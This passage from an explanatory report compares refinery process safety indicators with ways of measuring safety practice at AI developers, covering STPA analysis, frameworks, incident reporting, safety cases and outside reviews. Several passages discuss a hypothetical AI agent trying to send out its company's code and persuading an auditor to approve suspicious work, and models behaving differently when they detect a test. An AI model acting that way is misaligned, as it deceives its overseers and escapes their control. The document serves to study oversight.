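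The definitions have also changed. Since 2021, outdoor spills of strong acids have counted under Tier 2 instead of Tier 1, and spills of moderate acids no longer count under either. CCPS acknowledges that this may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount that escapes. Safety could therefore have worsened slightly since 2021 even though the rates stayed flat.

#### A good year with a major explosion

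In 2018 an explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, injured 36 workers and caused more than $550 million of damage, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Commends AFPM for Voluntary Action*. That year, US refineries had their second-lowest Tier 1 rate since the series began in 2011. The rate counts a disaster as one event, the same as a much smaller release. To address this, the 2021 edition of the standard required companies to weight Tier 1 events by severity.

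Some of the most valuable changes since Texas City, such as moving contractors' trailers, may have had nothing to do with indicators. Everyone killed at Texas City was in or around the contractors' trailers, and a later API standard restricted where companies could put them. Husky had moved its contractors' trailers out of the refinery and from 2013 required blast-resistant ones during major maintenance. Moving a trailer doesn't prevent an explosion, but it can save the people who would have been inside. Because companies adopted indicators and other safety measures in the same years, we can't tell from the national trend how much the indicators contributed.

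In oil and gas production, explosions, fires and burns still caused 41 percent of the 32 deaths that companies reported to an international industry association for 2024, according to JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips*. The fatal accident rate had fallen by more than 90 percent since 1985, but it includes every kind of fatal accident, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from process safety.

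### Do the lower tiers predict the upper ones?

The four tiers are usually drawn as a pyramid, much like Heinrich's triangle. According to an article in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' magazine (AIChE, 2016), well-chosen indicators would serve as a "crystal ball", and more frequent minor events might mean that a serious one was imminent.

Researchers have not shown that this works. Mazri writes that a linear relationship between the levels of the pyramid has "never been proven valid" in process safety. *Process safety indicators, a review of literature*, by Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues, concludes that nobody has yet found a "silver bullet". JPT's *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries* reports that a review initiated by Norway's petroleum safety regulator also found no proof or agreement about which indicators are valid and reliable. At the 2012 hearing, Gomez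 knew of no rigorous published study showing that one indicator was better than another, and said that the companies had the data needed for such a study.

National totals cannot show whether small releases predict large ones. Between the first two periods in API's figures, Tier 1 rates fell by 31 percent and Tier 2 rates by 27 percent. We would expect this if small releases predicted large ones, but also if refineries had improved their maintenance or become stricter about what they counted as an event. In 2015, however, the Tier 2 rate fell by 11 percent while the Tier 1 rate rose by 22 percent. A proper test would follow individual sites to see whether those with more Tier 3 events later had more Tier 1 events than similar sites.

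Small leaks are worth acting on even without such a test, because they can get past the same barriers as large ones. Gomez gave the example of a gasket that changes colour when hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, seeps through it. A plant can replace that gasket without waiting for a statistical study.

### Numbers that depend on trust

The companies report the public figures themselves, and the evidence on under-reporting is mostly testimony. Nibarger told the hearing about a refinery where workers had raised problems that led OSHA to cite the company. The workers did not repeat their concerns when they later met OSHA and the company together, and afterwards said they feared retaliation.

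Honest sites can also produce very different numbers. The Board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, said that staff at Texas City had found they could record 23,000 near misses a year under one definition and a few hundred under another. By then, workers largely ran the refinery's near-miss programme. According to Nibarger, they had become more willing to report problems because investigators looked for causes instead of someone to blame.

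If a site starts reporting more near misses, the plant may be getting more dangerous, or its workers may be less afraid to report them. Mazri suggests that a company training its staff to notice process safety problems could treat a rise in reports as a sign of success. That would be reasonable for judging the training, but the company would need an independent check on the equipment before it could also use the rise to measure danger.

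### The recommendation still open

By March 2025, when it published *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the Chemical Safety Board had closed 25 of the 26 recommendations from its investigation. In the review, the Board praises new standards on trailers, relief systems, worker fatigue and indicators, but gives no figures on whether accidents have become rarer. In October 2022, it had accepted API's indicator standard as an "acceptable alternative" to what it had asked for, although its Tier 3 and 4 indicators were still for internal use.

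In the recommendation that remains open, the Board asks OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts before they go ahead. The Board believes such reviews at BP would have made the Texas City explosion less likely, and it rates OSHA's response as unacceptable. In March 2025, federal process safety rules still did not require a refinery to review a budget cut like the 25 percent cut BP's refining leaders requested a few months before the explosion.

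## What could an AI developer measure beyond model failures?

A refinery that follows the British regulator's guide starts with an accident it wants to prevent and works back to the barriers that should stop it. An AI developer could do the same, but many of its barriers are people and procedures, such as a manager who approves releases or a team that can stop a test. Before choosing indicators for these, the developer needs to map who controls what and how they find out whether their decisions worked.

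### Mapping a system with STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for drawing such a map and searching it for hazards. It grew out of Nancy Leveson's theory that safety depends on how people, technology and organisations interact. Engineers already use it for aircraft, cars and railways. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains its first steps through two parallel examples, one of builders repairing a roof and one of an AI developer.

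1. **Losses.** Analysts list the outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. On the roof, this is a worker's death. For an AI developer, it could be a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide.
2. **Hazards.** These are conditions of the system that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough, such as an open roof edge or a faulty version of the chatbot in public use. Analysts consider only what the organisation can control. The builders can fence their own roof but not the neighbour's.
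3. **Control structure.** Analysts draw a diagram of controllers and the things they control. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. Instructions run down the diagram and feedback runs back up.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For every instruction in the diagram, analysts ask how it could lead to a hazard.
5. **Loss scenarios.** Analysts then work out why someone might take each unsafe action, or why a safe instruction might have no effect.

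The fourth step always uses the same four questions. Suppose the instruction is a manager's approval of a change to a chatbot.

| Question | Unsafe version |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the instruction? | a repair waits for approval while the faulty version stays in use |
| What if giving it causes the hazard? | the manager approves a change that makes the chatbot encourage self-harm |
| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | the manager approves the change before anyone has evaluated it |
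| What if it lasts too long or ends too soon? | the approval still applies after engineers have edited the change again |

The third row could have several explanations. The manager may believe that the change is too small to need a test, the evaluation team may have no power to delay a launch, or the results may go to someone else. These are all systemic weaknesses that the analysts can find before anything goes wrong.

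The results depend on whether the diagram matches what people actually do. In May 2025, someone at xAI bypassed the review process to change Grok's instructions. A diagram of only the official process would have omitted that route.

### What the 2025 analysis found

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent might try to send the company's secret code to outsiders. The analysis listed six losses and more than a dozen hazards, then followed one hazard through four unsafe control actions.

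In one scenario, the security team detects an attempt to send out code but delays shutting the agent down. Mylius traced the delay to several causes. The company wanted to finish urgent research, the security staff lacked the authority to overrule research leaders, and the team wrongly believed that closer monitoring would be enough. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. In a third, a command to wipe the agent's memory fails, and nobody knows because the system never checks whether the wipe worked.

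Testing the agent's answers would not reveal that security staff lack the authority to stop it. Nine months after Mylius's paper, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue after an alert. OpenAI describes this as a misjudgement, not the result of pressure from research leaders, but the unsafe action was much the same.

The analysis is weaker evidence that STPA finds more than other methods do. Mylius found causes that an existing outline of a safety case for the same scenario had not spelled out, but its writers had not meant it to be exhaustive. Nobody gave the same scenario to a second team with a different method. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and recommends that AI companies run a trial. The company was also imaginary, so the study can't show whether real security teams have too little authority.

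#### How much work it takes

Mylius does not say how long the analysis took, but cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. If they worked half-time, that is about five months of full-time work for one person. They found defects, and fixing them "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if Google had done the analysis earlier. However, the trial concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI safety, and it is easier to see what would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

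Much of the work is finding out how an organisation operates. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems. For an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For image generators, the lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. For a program that warns doctors about infections in premature babies, the main sources were one meeting and a published article.

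The steps worked for all three, but Rismani and colleagues had to adapt them. People agree that a plane crash is a loss but disagree about which AI outputs are harmful, so even the first step is harder for AI. In response to the objection that STPA is too slow, Mylius suggests that companies start with the losses they most want to avoid. They would still need a detailed control diagram.

### From the map to indicators

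The last step of STPA produces safety requirements, such as "nobody releases a change without a fresh evaluation". A developer can turn a requirement into an indicator by counting how often people break it. The indicators below follow Hopkins's distinction between safety work done, failures found by that work and failures revealed in use.

| Type | Indicator | How people could improve the number without improving safety |
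|---|---|---|
| Work done | changes released without a fresh evaluation | bundle many edits into one "change", or run a token test |
| Work done | overdue actions from safety reviews | move the deadlines, or close an action once someone has written a plan |
| Work done | time from report to fix | start the clock late, or block only the exact wording in the report |
| Failures found | share of evaluated changes that fail | make the tests easier, or repeat them until the change passes |
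| Failures found | planted attacks that monitors miss | warn the staff, or reuse old attacks |
| Revealed in use | problems first found by outsiders | make reporting harder, or stop giving researchers access |

The first indicator depends on what counts as a change. Both of Grok's failures in 2025 began with changes outside the model, so a count limited to new model versions would have excluded those changes. The definition of a change should also cover system prompts, filters and the tools an agent can use.

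Average time to fix can mislead even if nobody cheats. Suppose users report ten problems. The developer fixes nine in two days each, but the hardest is still open after 90 days. The average is two days because it only includes completed repairs. A developer can avoid this by also reporting the age of its oldest unfixed problem.

Outsiders may report fewer problems because the product is safer, or because the company has made its reporting form harder to find. The number of reports is therefore more useful alongside a measure of how easy reporting is, such as how many outside researchers have access. A falling failure rate in evaluations also needs an independent check, because an evaluation can miss faults if the model detects the test and behaves differently.

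### A quarter at an invented developer

Suppose a developer sends its chatbot the same 1,000 harmful requests every quarter. The refusal score rises from 97 to 99 percent, so harmful answers fall from 30 to 10. In the same quarter, staff make 40 changes to the chatbot. They re-evaluate 34 of them before release, and 5 of those fail. Users then find 3 more problems.

| Series | Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
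|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 97% to 99% | the chatbot refuses more of these requests | whether it now refuses harmless requests too |
| Changes re-evaluated | 34 of 40 (85%) | six changes went out without a fresh test | whether the tests were any good |
| Evaluated changes that failed | 5 of 34 (15%) | changes often introduce faults, and tests catch some | whether staff fixed all five before release |
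| Problems found by users | 3 | some faults got past the tests or around them | how many users kept quiet |

An executive who saw only the first row would conclude that safety had improved, and for direct requests of this kind it probably had. A developer can raise the refusal score by making its chatbot refuse more requests of every kind. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that guards against this by also measuring whether models answer harmless requests. The index includes a test of whether models keep refusing when users try common tricks. But a better refusal test wouldn't reveal that staff had skipped six evaluations.

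The 85 percent figure has no margin of error because it covers every change in the quarter. Anyone with the records can look up the six changes that staff skipped. The 15 percent figure is much less certain as a guide to other changes because it comes from only 34 tests. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 31 percent.

If each of the six untested changes had a 5 in 34 (about 15 percent) chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one was faulty is 1 − (29/34)⁶, or about 61 percent. Across the interval, that chance ranges from about 26 to 89 percent. The skipped changes may also differ from the tested ones. The risk is lower if staff skipped only trivial edits, but it may be higher if they skipped whatever was running late.

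#### Where the three problems came from

The number of problems users found matters less than their source, so staff should trace each one.

If the three problems came from three of the six untested changes, the developer should suspect that people are skipping evaluations for the riskiest changes. The chance of three or more of the six being faulty would be only about 4 percent if untested changes were no riskier than tested ones. If all three came from changes that had passed, the tests need work, because 3 of 29 passes were wrong. If the problems were in parts of the product that nobody had changed, testing every change would not have found them.

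The next quarter could go in two quite different directions while the refusal score stays at 99 percent.

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Changes re-evaluated | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Evaluated changes that failed | 8 | 1 |
| Problems found by users | 1 | 6 |

The first quarter is probably the better one because staff caught most of the faults before users did, though it looks worse to a manager whose bonus depends on having few failed evaluations. In the second, the tests have probably become too easy. Both conclusions assume that people use the product about as much as before and are just as likely to report problems.

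### Thresholds that require action

Indicators are of little use if nobody has to respond to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of indicator that link measurements to decisions. Key risk indicators are measurable proxies for how large a risk is, and key control indicators are measurable proxies for how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must meet a threshold of its own.

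Suppose a developer decides that once a model can complete half of a set of cyberattack tasks, its safeguards must block at least 99.9 percent of attempts to misuse it for such attacks. If they block only 99 percent, the developer pauses development or release until they improve. The developer could set a similar rule for its staff, for example by allowing internal tests of the model only once staff respond to 95 percent of serious alerts within 30 minutes.

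The thresholds should follow from a decision about how much risk is acceptable, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. Developers have mostly not made that decision in public. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks in which 12 companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

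### Reporting incidents and near misses

A developer can also learn from failures that other companies report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) looked at reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care. They found that designers of a reporting system usually have to choose between learning from failures and holding companies responsible, because people who expect a penalty have a reason to keep quiet.

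American aviation has separate systems for reporting accidents and smaller problems. Airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. Pilots and other staff can voluntarily report smaller problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names of the people who report, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The voluntary system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

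Railways copied this model with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Several of the FAA's other reporting schemes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

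#### What to report

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. A reporting rule that covers only serious harm would therefore miss most of the incidents staff could learn from. For an AI developer, a near miss could be an agent that tries to delete a customer's files but is blocked because it lacks permission. The customer loses nothing, but another company may give the same agent permission to delete files.

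Companies can take advantage of a vague or narrow definition. Some American states required companies to report stolen data unless the data were encrypted, and some companies failed to report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. Carmakers used similar tactics when the rules on reporting safety defects were unclear. One carmaker denied that certain faults affected safety, then recalled cars because of them.

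Who hears about a problem also matters. In a European survey, 81 percent of consumers who had trouble with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a government agency. Many people use AI models through other companies' products. If they behave like other consumers, a developer that counts only the reports it receives will miss many problems users find.

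### What developers must do, and what they have promised

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. They can show they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, whose safety and security chapter deals with those risks. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management, according to Stelling and colleagues. The Act also provides for reports of serious incidents. Wei and Heim find its definition of an incident somewhat ambiguous, but note that a company can file a first report quickly and add details later.

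California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. Covering internal use matters because the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own research environment. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation.

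The fines could encourage developers to word their frameworks cautiously. If the invented developer's framework promised a fresh evaluation before every release, its six skipped evaluations might count as six violations and cost up to $6 million. If the framework promised evaluations only "as appropriate", the company might owe nothing. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks use such language for important decisions such as pausing development.

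#### The White House accord

Six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December 2026.

| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| end of December 2026 | set up a team of their own to watch how safe their models are |
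| end of December 2026 | bring in an outside auditor |
| end of December 2026 | publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| end of January 2027 | adopt basic company rules for those safeguards |
| end of January 2027 | try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

These promises go a step beyond model scores because they concern the organisation, but a company can fulfil most of them without showing that the measures work. For example, it could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, before the auditor had examined anything. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

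Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, all of which would create a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Two would rely on independent organisations to check developers. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

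### How outsiders rate developers

The latest broad rating of developers' practices is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to governance. The institute collected public documents, benchmark results and answers to a survey it sent the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

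Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the 12 companies only on what their frameworks committed them to do, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Five companies appear in both ratings.

| Developer | Institute: overall | Institute: governance | SaferAI: overall | SaferAI: governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 34% | 49% |
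| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 16% | 16% |

Of the other companies in the institute's index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Cohere had the lowest score in SaferAI's rating, 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

Both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they differ on Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's framework contained more discretionary wording, while Meta's contained more commitments to model risks and monitor products after release. The institute also considered research, published test results and other evidence. The December 2025 scores are now partly out of date because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. The institute's reviewers want Anthropic to restore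 the promises to pause that it weakened in the new version.

SaferAI's results suggest that better governance is feasible. A framework combining the companies' best governance commitments would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, a gap they share with the published benchmarks.

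#### What a grade can hide

The institute's grades depend heavily on judgement. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Small differences in score can also change a letter grade. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C with a score only 0.02 below the value of a C+.

SaferAI publishes the reasons for all 780 of its scores, which makes the scores easier to challenge. Its researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and readers can use the published reasons to check whether G42 deserved its score.

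A company can also respond to a rating by improving its documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for reputational reasons. This problem is already familiar from indicators that assess models rather than organisations.

### Can outsiders check any of this?

Stelling and colleagues say a framework can mislead because a company may do more than it writes down, and so get too low a score, or may do less than it promises. For example, xAI promised in a draft framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones without independent audits.

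The Future of Life Institute also reported that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. Developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisers. Outsiders can read a rule that grants this power, but they would need internal records to know how often leaders use it.

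The invented developer would face the same problem if it published its figures. Readers would learn that it had skipped six of 40 evaluations, and might prefer a rival that published nothing. Because honest reporting could make a developer look worse than its rivals, every company should be required to publish these figures using common definitions.

An auditor with access to the release records could quickly check the 34 evaluations by choosing several changes at random and asking for the test results. Checking whether the log of 40 changes was complete would take longer, because the auditor would have to compare it with the software that reached users. Judging the quality of the evaluations would take expertise as well as access. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company can meet a commitment to outside auditing by choosing auditors who lack the expertise or independence to challenge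 it.

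## How can risks that resist counting be assessed?

An auditor who reads a developer's release records has to know what to look for, but some warnings fit no category anyone has written down. One example is the odd cold-temperature incident before the explosion at Esso's Longford plant. Esso could hardly have counted such incidents, because nobody would have thought of the category beforehand. Managers could have learned far more by asking why the equipment had become so cold and what would happen if it did so again.

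In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins cites research that found warning signs before virtually every major accident. Similar signs may appear at plants that never have a major accident, so somebody has to judge which signs deserve attention. Companies and regulators have tried to organise that judgement by questioning staff, protecting people who report problems, requiring written arguments for safety and letting in outside investigators.

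### Two assessments before two accidents

In late 2004 the top manager of the Texas City refinery asked for the "brutal facts" about its leadership and culture. The Telos Group, a consultancy, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including the leadership team and 69 supervisors. It reported in January 2005, two months before the explosion. Its main findings, as quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, were that production pressure, time pressure and understaffing were the major causes of accidents, that training was inadequate, and that many people felt investigators were too quick to blame operators. Senior contractors pointed out specific hazards that they said would not be found at other plants in the area.

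The consultants also explained how the injury rate could improve while the equipment decayed. Managers looked after personal safety because they were judged on it during their own time in the job. They could put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". Nobody could have learned of this reasoning from BP's counts, though it helps explain why several of those counts were getting worse.

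The refinery's leaders accepted the findings and presented them in February to two visiting BP vice presidents. They also asked for another $41 million of the 2005 budget cuts to be restored in 2006. The money would have arrived after the explosion even if the executives had agreed at once. The refinery's top manager later told supervisors that senior executives had "high praise" for the site's response on safety culture.

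BP's managers had also misapplied earlier judgements of this kind. A written judgement leaves its readers to decide what the problem is, and the managers chose problems they already knew how to manage. In 2003 the company auditors' first recommendation was that the refinery's leaders stop tolerating overdue safety actions, late inspections and unaddressed major risks. The refinery responded with a programme that dealt largely with whether workers followed rules. The next year BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 audits from across the company and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 business units. The head of refining and marketing then told managers to check compliance with rules that mostly covered personal safety, such as working at heights.

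#### Deepwater Horizon

The evidence from Deepwater Horizon is more mixed. Transocean commissioned a review of its safety culture in October 2009, after four fatal accidents. Lloyd's Register, a British risk-management firm, questioned the rig's crew in March 2010, about a month before the blowout. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the reviewers found the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. Almost everyone felt able to raise concerns and expected the rig's managers to act on them. The weaknesses were mostly higher up in the company. Workers felt they had little influence over the division or the company, and Transocean applied its risk policies inconsistently.

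In July 2010 the New York Times published a more negative account of the Lloyd's Register survey, saying that many workers feared reprisals for reporting mistakes and that some had entered false data in the rig's safety tracking system. That account is closer to what crew members told investigators about the observation cards. The summary report that the Board quotes is dated 2 July 2010, ten weeks after the blowout, so it isn't evidence that Transocean's executives ignored a clear warning.

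The crew's good opinion of the rig's safety also depended partly on its count of lost-time injuries, which they told the reviewers was a "key driver" of safe behaviour. So although the reviewers had set out to look beyond the numbers, some of the opinions they heard reflected the injury record. The crew also considered Transocean's job-planning method sound, but the Board found that the company had not properly carried out its planning and risk management at Macondo.

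### How far to trust surveys and interviews

A good culture assessment compares what people say with what they do. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends asking workers what they think, finding out why they think it, and checking their answers against actual practice. For example, if managers say anyone can stop an unsafe job, the assessor should ask when someone last did so and what happened to that person.

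Experts can reach opposite conclusions about the same company. After the Macondo disaster, BP commissioned an expert report, which concluded that the company had "succeeded in creating a well elaborated safety culture". It cited BP's policies and its efforts to learn from incidents. The Board concluded that BP's culture did not promote process safety. The conclusions differ partly because BP's expert did not assess whether staff at Macondo had followed the company's risk policies. BP had also commissioned the report for a court case in which it was defending itself.

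The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel used a broader mix of methods. It surveyed the workforce at all five refineries, interviewed staff and executives, held public meetings nearby, and sent technical consultants to review process safety on site. It found a very open and trusting environment at Cherry Point and a generally good one at Carson, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting.

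Texas City and Toledo were also the two refineries with the most losses of containment in 2005. This is weak evidence that the Panel's judgements of trust reflect real danger. Even if trust and leaks were unrelated, there would be a 30 percent chance that the two leakiest of the five refineries were both among the three with low trust. The Panel had also seen the leak figures, which could have influenced its judgement.

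Larger studies have compared survey scores with outcomes. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined earlier research and found that injuries predicted an organisation's survey scores better than the scores predicted injuries. People may rate their workplace as unsafe because a colleague has just been hurt. Injuries are also the wrong outcome to study when the concern is explosions. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) studied a more relevant outcome, plant performance, and surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites. Sites with better scores tended to do better on some performance measures, but this correlation doesn't show that changing the culture would change performance.

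AI developers also question their staff, and the answers can be just as hard to interpret. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and cited as evidence a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR had already found that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, even from people who use the models every day.

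### Protecting people who report

Unlike a survey, which asks everyone the same questions, a reporting scheme depends on the few people who have seen something wrong. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board draws on the work of James Reason, who studied the organisational causes of accidents. Reason argued that people report errors only in a "just culture", in which managers protect those who come forward and punish only reckless or similarly serious behaviour.

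The Texas City refinery had several reporting programmes, but staff logged five of the eight earlier releases from the tower's stack as environmental releases and left the other three out of BP's databases. A team that investigated a March 2004 fire at the refinery wrote that "bad news is not encouraged" and that the site's incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes.

That year the refinery introduced a policy called "Just Culture", under which managers would punish wilful breaches of the rules and spare genuine mistakes. But the top manager also sped up the use of punishment to create a "culture of discipline". In most start-ups, operators let the liquid in the tower rise above the gauge's range. An operator who reported doing this might have to admit to a deliberate breach, while one who stayed silent ran little risk because managers were not checking the computer records.

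Staff at AI companies may also see problems that no test covers, but their employers have sometimes discouraged them from speaking up. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity, and it released former staff from the agreements.

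California's SB 53 now forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Because of the job restriction, an engineer who notices a problem while doing other work may not be protected.

A report is only the start of an assessment, because the person making it can be mistaken or may see only part of the problem. Whoever receives it also needs the power to act. The Deepwater Horizon crew told reviewers that they could get a problem fixed if the rig's managers controlled it, but a crew can't change a company's budget or well-control policy that way. It is also hard to show that reporting schemes prevent accidents. American aviation has a large reporting scheme and few fatal crashes, but its aircraft and training have improved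 over the same decades.

### Arguing that a system is safe

A company that writes a safety case has to give evidence for each step of its argument. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

An AI developer might support its claim that an agent will not leak the company's code by arguing that the agent has no route to the internet, that a monitor would detect any attempt to find one, and that staff would stop the agent in time. A reviewer can challenge each step separately. The third step depends on who is on call and what they are allowed to do, which a test of the model would not cover.

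In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR judged the argument separately from its conclusion. It criticized the survey and pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked a route to harm, since AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it. METR said it would probably disagree with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers could not learn from a pass-fail score alone that a developer had reached the right conclusion for poor reasons.

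Reviewers may still disagree about how much confidence an argument deserves. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks, and found it hard to quantify their confidence. Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on ten independent steps, each 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰).

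#### The Nimrod

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case should have identified the danger.

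Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified" when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", a name meant to remind their writers to look for dangers.

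An AI developer has a similar reason to start from the answer it wants, because a release may depend on that answer. Greenblatt made a more basic objection in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). He argued that if very powerful AI arrives within about four years, companies probably won't be able to produce convincing safety arguments in time and are unlikely to stop work until they can. A rule that requires a safety case might then lead to a weak document instead of a pause.

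It is also hard to test whether safety cases prevent accidents. Governments usually impose them on a whole industry at once, together with other reforms, so there is no similar group of companies to compare against.

### Investigators with inside access

QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that an outside reviewer adds little without the time and willingness to check the work. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a review's value also depends on access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or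 removed any part of it, but made no redactions.

In a third, much deeper project, METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing, computing power, surveys and the performance of unreleased models. The team did not have unrestricted access to those models or Anthropic's internal systems.

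#### Just under two

With this access, METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

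METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement of "less than two" was consistent with that number, but readers could not have known how close the number was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had.

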